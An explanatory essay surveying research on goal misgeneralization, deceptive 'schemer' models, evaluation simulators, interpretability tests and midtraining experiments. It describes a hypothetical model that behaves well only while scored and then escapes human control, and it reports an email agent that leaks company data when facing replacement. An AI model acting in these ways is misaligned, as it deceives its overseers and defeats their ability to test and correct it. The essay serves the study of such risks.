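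The follow-up post proposes a test that counts this as goal misgeneralization if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and as specification gaming otherwise. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater, so the answer could depend on who saw a given prompt. A third possibility is that the model may have been doing what its designers asked of it at the time. According to OpenAI's paper, the team allowed the model to produce harmful output on request and planned to work on refusals later.

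In a game such as CoinRun, anyone can look up the reward function and check what reward it would give in a new situation. When the reward comes from thousands of human judgments, it is hard to tell whether it was correct. According to the post, judging this will probably get harder as systems become more complicated.

### Two models with the same record

In all these examples the failure is visible once the situation changes, and the designers could respond by adding such situations to training. Shah and colleagues end with a hypothetical case where this remedy may not work, involving two very capable AI systems. The *intended model* does what its designers want. The *deceptive model* has some other goal, but is "smart enough to know that it will be penalised" for acting on it during training. It therefore behaves well during training, then tries to escape human control to pursue its own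 goal.

The intended and deceptive models earn the same scores in training, and more feedback of the same kind does not distinguish them. Moving the coin revealed the CoinRun agent's goal because the agent did not recognize that it was in training, and ran past the coin even while its behaviour was being scored. If designers add a new situation to the deceptive model's training, it recognizes that it is being scored there too, and acts as the intended model would. A situation can distinguish the two only if the deceptive model thinks it can act on its real goal without consequences.

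Behavioural tests could still be of some use, because a deceptive model could misjudge whether it is being watched, but the argument assumes that it does not. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion more formally: if models can adapt to signs of being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests does not show which of several possible goals a model has.

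A deceptive model with a perfect record can exist without being a likely result of training. Shah and colleagues present the pair to show that correct feedback cannot rule out the deceptive model, and they call for research into how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

### Training a model to be honest

Friedl and colleagues prove that training a model to answer questions honestly runs into the same difficulty, so we can't simply avoid the problem by training for honesty and then asking the model about its plans. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the model considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest decision but not a truthful one. For highly capable models with enough information, honest and truthful answers coincide under certain conditions, so rewarding true answers looks like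 a sensible way to train honesty.

The trouble comes from what Friedl and colleagues call the *evaluation simulator*, a model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct, like the code-checking model that predicts the engineer's labels. It is simpler than the deceptive model because it need not plan to escape control, but it can also have a perfect training record.

Their impossibility theorem makes four assumptions:

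- The reward pays for answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is never wrong in the training situations.
- The evaluator is wrong in some situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between models that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof applies the paper's lemma on ambiguous training environments to two utility functions. One rewards the most probable answer given what the model observes, and the other rewards agreeing with the evaluator. The two have the same optimal policies only as long as the evaluator is right.

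If developers add the difficult situations to training, the feedback on them will be wrong, because those are the situations in which the evaluator is wrong. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, then every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Adding difficult questions with predictably wrong marks therefore turns a risk of dishonesty into a certainty, at least for a model that is a perfect optimizer. Developers need better evaluators if they want to solve this problem with feedback alone.

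Like the lemma, the impossibility theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference and does not give the probability of a bad outcome. The theorem would not cover a strategy that developers knew to favour honest models, even if that strategy used only feedback on answers. The framework also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and it covers only questions about the value of a variable. Friedl and colleagues expect that dropping the assumption of shared variables would make the problem harder.

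### Looking inside the model

The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than the model's behaviour. The intended and deceptive models give the same answers in training, but their parameters must differ, or they could not behave differently later. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using it to provide feedback in training.

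*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on 720 fine-tuned copies of a small language model. Each copy had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no, based on one to four of the ten facts it received. In one scenario, the rule determined whether the model would violate a safety policy, depending on facts such as the level of oversight. The researchers trained some copies to explain their rule correctly, some to give a confident but false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some to give no explanation. Another AI system then predicted a copy's further decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of an interpretability tool.

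When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any of the tools. When they were false or missing, which is the case that matters for a deceptive model, the best tools raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. Several other well-known methods gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones the model used. An automated search through 78 experiments found only modest further gains.

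The tests used a small model and only ten examples at a time, so they do not show what interpretability could eventually achieve. But Zhong and colleagues chose conditions that should have been favourable. The rules were simple and the list of facts that might matter was short, whereas an auditor looking for a deceptive model's goal would have no such list.

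## What decides between goals that fit the same training

Behavioural tests and today's interpretability tools often cannot identify a capable model's goal, so it matters which of the fitting goals training tends to produce. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that nobody can know this, and that language models therefore cannot be reliably aligned. He compares two things a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the data from before that date fit both.

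That date has since passed, but a similar rival exists for every later date. Arvan adds that tests cannot cover the situation that matters most, because no language model has ever had power over humanity. He thinks societies can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only in the way they get it from people, through police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour.

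This is a version of Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, and it applies to all learning from experience. The evidence that police deter crime also fits the hypothesis that they will deter it only until next January. If hypotheses like this one make safety tests worthless, they make Arvan's own remedy worthless too.

Rival goals can also be infinite in number and still be improbable, even taken together. Someone could give "tell the truth" a probability of 0.9 and the dated rivals 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, and the rivals' probabilities would add up to only 0.1. These numbers are arbitrary, and better ones would have to come from knowledge of inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that every inference from seen to unseen data depends on this bias.

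Arvan's example is more worrying if we drop the date and keep the part about power. Shah and colleagues' deceptive model would have a reason to change its behaviour once it gained power, whereas nothing makes a change at one midnight more likely than at another. That is a reason to take this rival seriously, but it doesn't show that training produces it.

### Counting goals

A related argument concludes that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a deceptive model of this kind, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls a "schemer". According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training.

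*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. It cites an experiment in which networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Of all the functions that fit those examples, the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet the networks did generalize to new problems. Solutions that don't generalize were available, too. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that are nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, often with parameters close to those that ordinary training finds.

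Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. It depends on what "random" means, which is at least as ambiguous for goals as for chords.

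The best reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, critics point out that training selects among these settings, and that many more of them produce a simple function than a complicated one. A count of settings could therefore predict that networks learn to add. It would also favour simple goals, but the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the intended one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly warns that inductive bias may favour simplistic and dangerous solutions when the intended values are complex.

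CoinRun shows the limits of the comparison with addition. An ordinary test on new examples exposes a network that has only memorized its training data, but it doesn't expose an agent that runs to the right, because that agent does well on any new level with the coin at the end. Both "fetch the coin" and "run right" are general patterns, and the success of deep learning gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, though it does give a reason to discount stranger alternatives. One commenter notes that moving a few of the coins in training fixed most of the problem, although countless bizarre policies would also have fitted those levels.

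Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their case against counting cannot support such a low figure, since it removes an argument for scheming without supplying one against it. Their argument against scheming rests on a few brief remarks about inductive bias, such as that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little. The 2026 post takes a middle position, that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and experiments can address that question directly.

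### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, suggesting that it had learned colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found a flaw in the comparison. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

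The researchers built a simpler maze without this flaw, which cut training from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial parameters and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference and were just as competent. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

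This seems to result from how the agents receive colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and all three methods work equally well in training. An agent that relies on the red grid will have trouble seeing a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both objects.

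To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents against a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over a red line. Much, but not all, of what looked like a preference for colour or shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of grid.

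Chance can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a single agent could not tell whether it was typical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn anything very general, and they expect more complex agents could have real preferences between colour and shape.

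### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a good deal of regularity in agents' goals, which gives some hope of predicting them. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross or a black ring. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, for 108 agents in all, and recorded which object every agent reached first in mazes with two objects. The 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, included one colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training.

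These agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so their training did not require them to have consistent preferences between two. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players have ratings, and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. The method would have failed for an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, because no set of scores fits circular preferences.

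Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. The yellow gem result suggested that colour had more influence than shape, but the two studies used different objects and images, and the result with the colour grids shows how much such details can matter.

Agents also continued to value the features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal had none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

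Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates training without a neural network:

1. Represent the agent's goals by a few numbers, w, and choose a simple formula that turns w into the probability of reaching each object in a maze, or none.
2. Take the goal of the first training stage, and let p be the probability of reaching it according to the formula.
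3. Adjust w in small steps so as to increase p + τh(p). Here h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is and is greatest at p = 0.5, so a larger τ represents an agent that pursues its goal less reliably.
4. Do the same for the next stage, continuing from the w that the first stage produced.
5. Use the final w to predict the agent's choices between new pairs of objects, and compare these with the real agent's choices.

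A simplified case shows why this reproduces the findings. Suppose w has one value for each colour and each shape, all starting at 0, and an object's score is the sum of its two values. With τ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, p + τh(p) is greatest when the goal's score is 2, at which point the agent reaches the goal 88 per cent of the time. Each stage then raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they add up to 2.

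| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent already values red when it starts training on the red cross, so it is halfway to a score of 2 and has less to learn about crosses. The value of diamonds stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the order, as in the third row, swaps the values of the two shapes.

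The full method fitted the real agents' behaviour well, and also made good predictions for types of training that Brown and Young had not used to set it up. But it first needs data from similar agents and a list of the features that matter. A list of colours and shapes for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents would have left out the feature that mattered most. Each of the 108 agents also had a different training history, so an odd preference in any one of them could be due to its seed.

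### Cheese and values

Language models start with far more history than these agents, because they learn from huge amounts of text before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added to this history to influence which goal a model learns. They inserted a midtraining stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning on examples of behaviour. In this stage, the model is trained on documents that discuss its specification, a text in which developers describe how the model should behave and why.

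In the simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no values beyond cheese. One copy of a small language model was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. Both copies then had the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

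Models trained on the documents but given only general fine-tuning, with no cheese examples, showed the values less strongly, so both the documents and the examples contributed to the effect. In a more realistic test, an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. Midtraining combined with fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions, such as leaking company data, from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another.

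### A few conflicting examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this effect survives less tidy fine-tuning. The models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A set of rules called the Charter determines which crews qualify, based on criteria such as skill and recent workload, and then gives priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. It never mentions cost. The rival motive, Coin, is to maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

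As in the cheese example, midtraining determined which of two goals a model followed after training on examples that fit both. In midtraining, one model read documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another read about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the Charter and profit always favoured the same crew. In tests where the two favoured different crews, the first model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

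The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the Coin model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The midtraining documents contained 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the conflicting examples contained fewer than 100,000.

This is less surprising because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well and so give no reason to prefer either, while all 164 conflicting examples favour the same motive. Moving 2 per cent of the coins worked in CoinRun for the same reason. A small number of distinguishing examples can have a large effect, for better or worse depending on whether they are right. For a designer who wants the Charter followed, the 164 examples are errors in the feedback, so the resulting failure is not pure goal misgeneralization.

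The Charter model that had seen the conflicting examples could still state the rules, and it said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as the original Charter model did. A developer who only asked the model about its motives would have missed the change. The model also chose the Charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest one, which the original Charter model did not do.

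Midtraining was also a weak substitute for examples of particular rules. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the Charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. These gains shrank when the researchers used general descriptions of the two clauses in the midtraining documents instead of worked examples.

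The training method also made a difference. Baines and colleagues used a third model to compare imitation of ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. Midtraining on the Charter increased Charter-following by 34 percentage points after imitation, but only by 8 after reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning. Models trained the second way leaned towards profit regardless of their midtraining. This may be because finding the cheapest crew takes one comparison and applying the Charter takes several, though the experiment does not establish the cause. When the model reasoned step by step, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

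Most of these results come from a single training run per condition and from one artificial task. Baines and colleagues also used public midtraining methods, and they expect that leading AI companies have better ones.

One result from such a company is not encouraging, although it concerns a different kind of midtraining. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on documents about systems that choose to behave badly. The third copy was trained on neither set. The researchers then trained all three in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, coding and related questions.

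On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. They tended to disappear after reasoning training and in more realistic tests. In conversation, the two copies that had read documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

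OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. They did not test whether documents can settle an ambiguity in later examples, because the reasoning training contained no safety examples and so had no ambiguous cases like the cheese preferences or crew assignments. The researchers suggest trying other kinds of documents, including ones about a model's specification, as Li and colleagues did.
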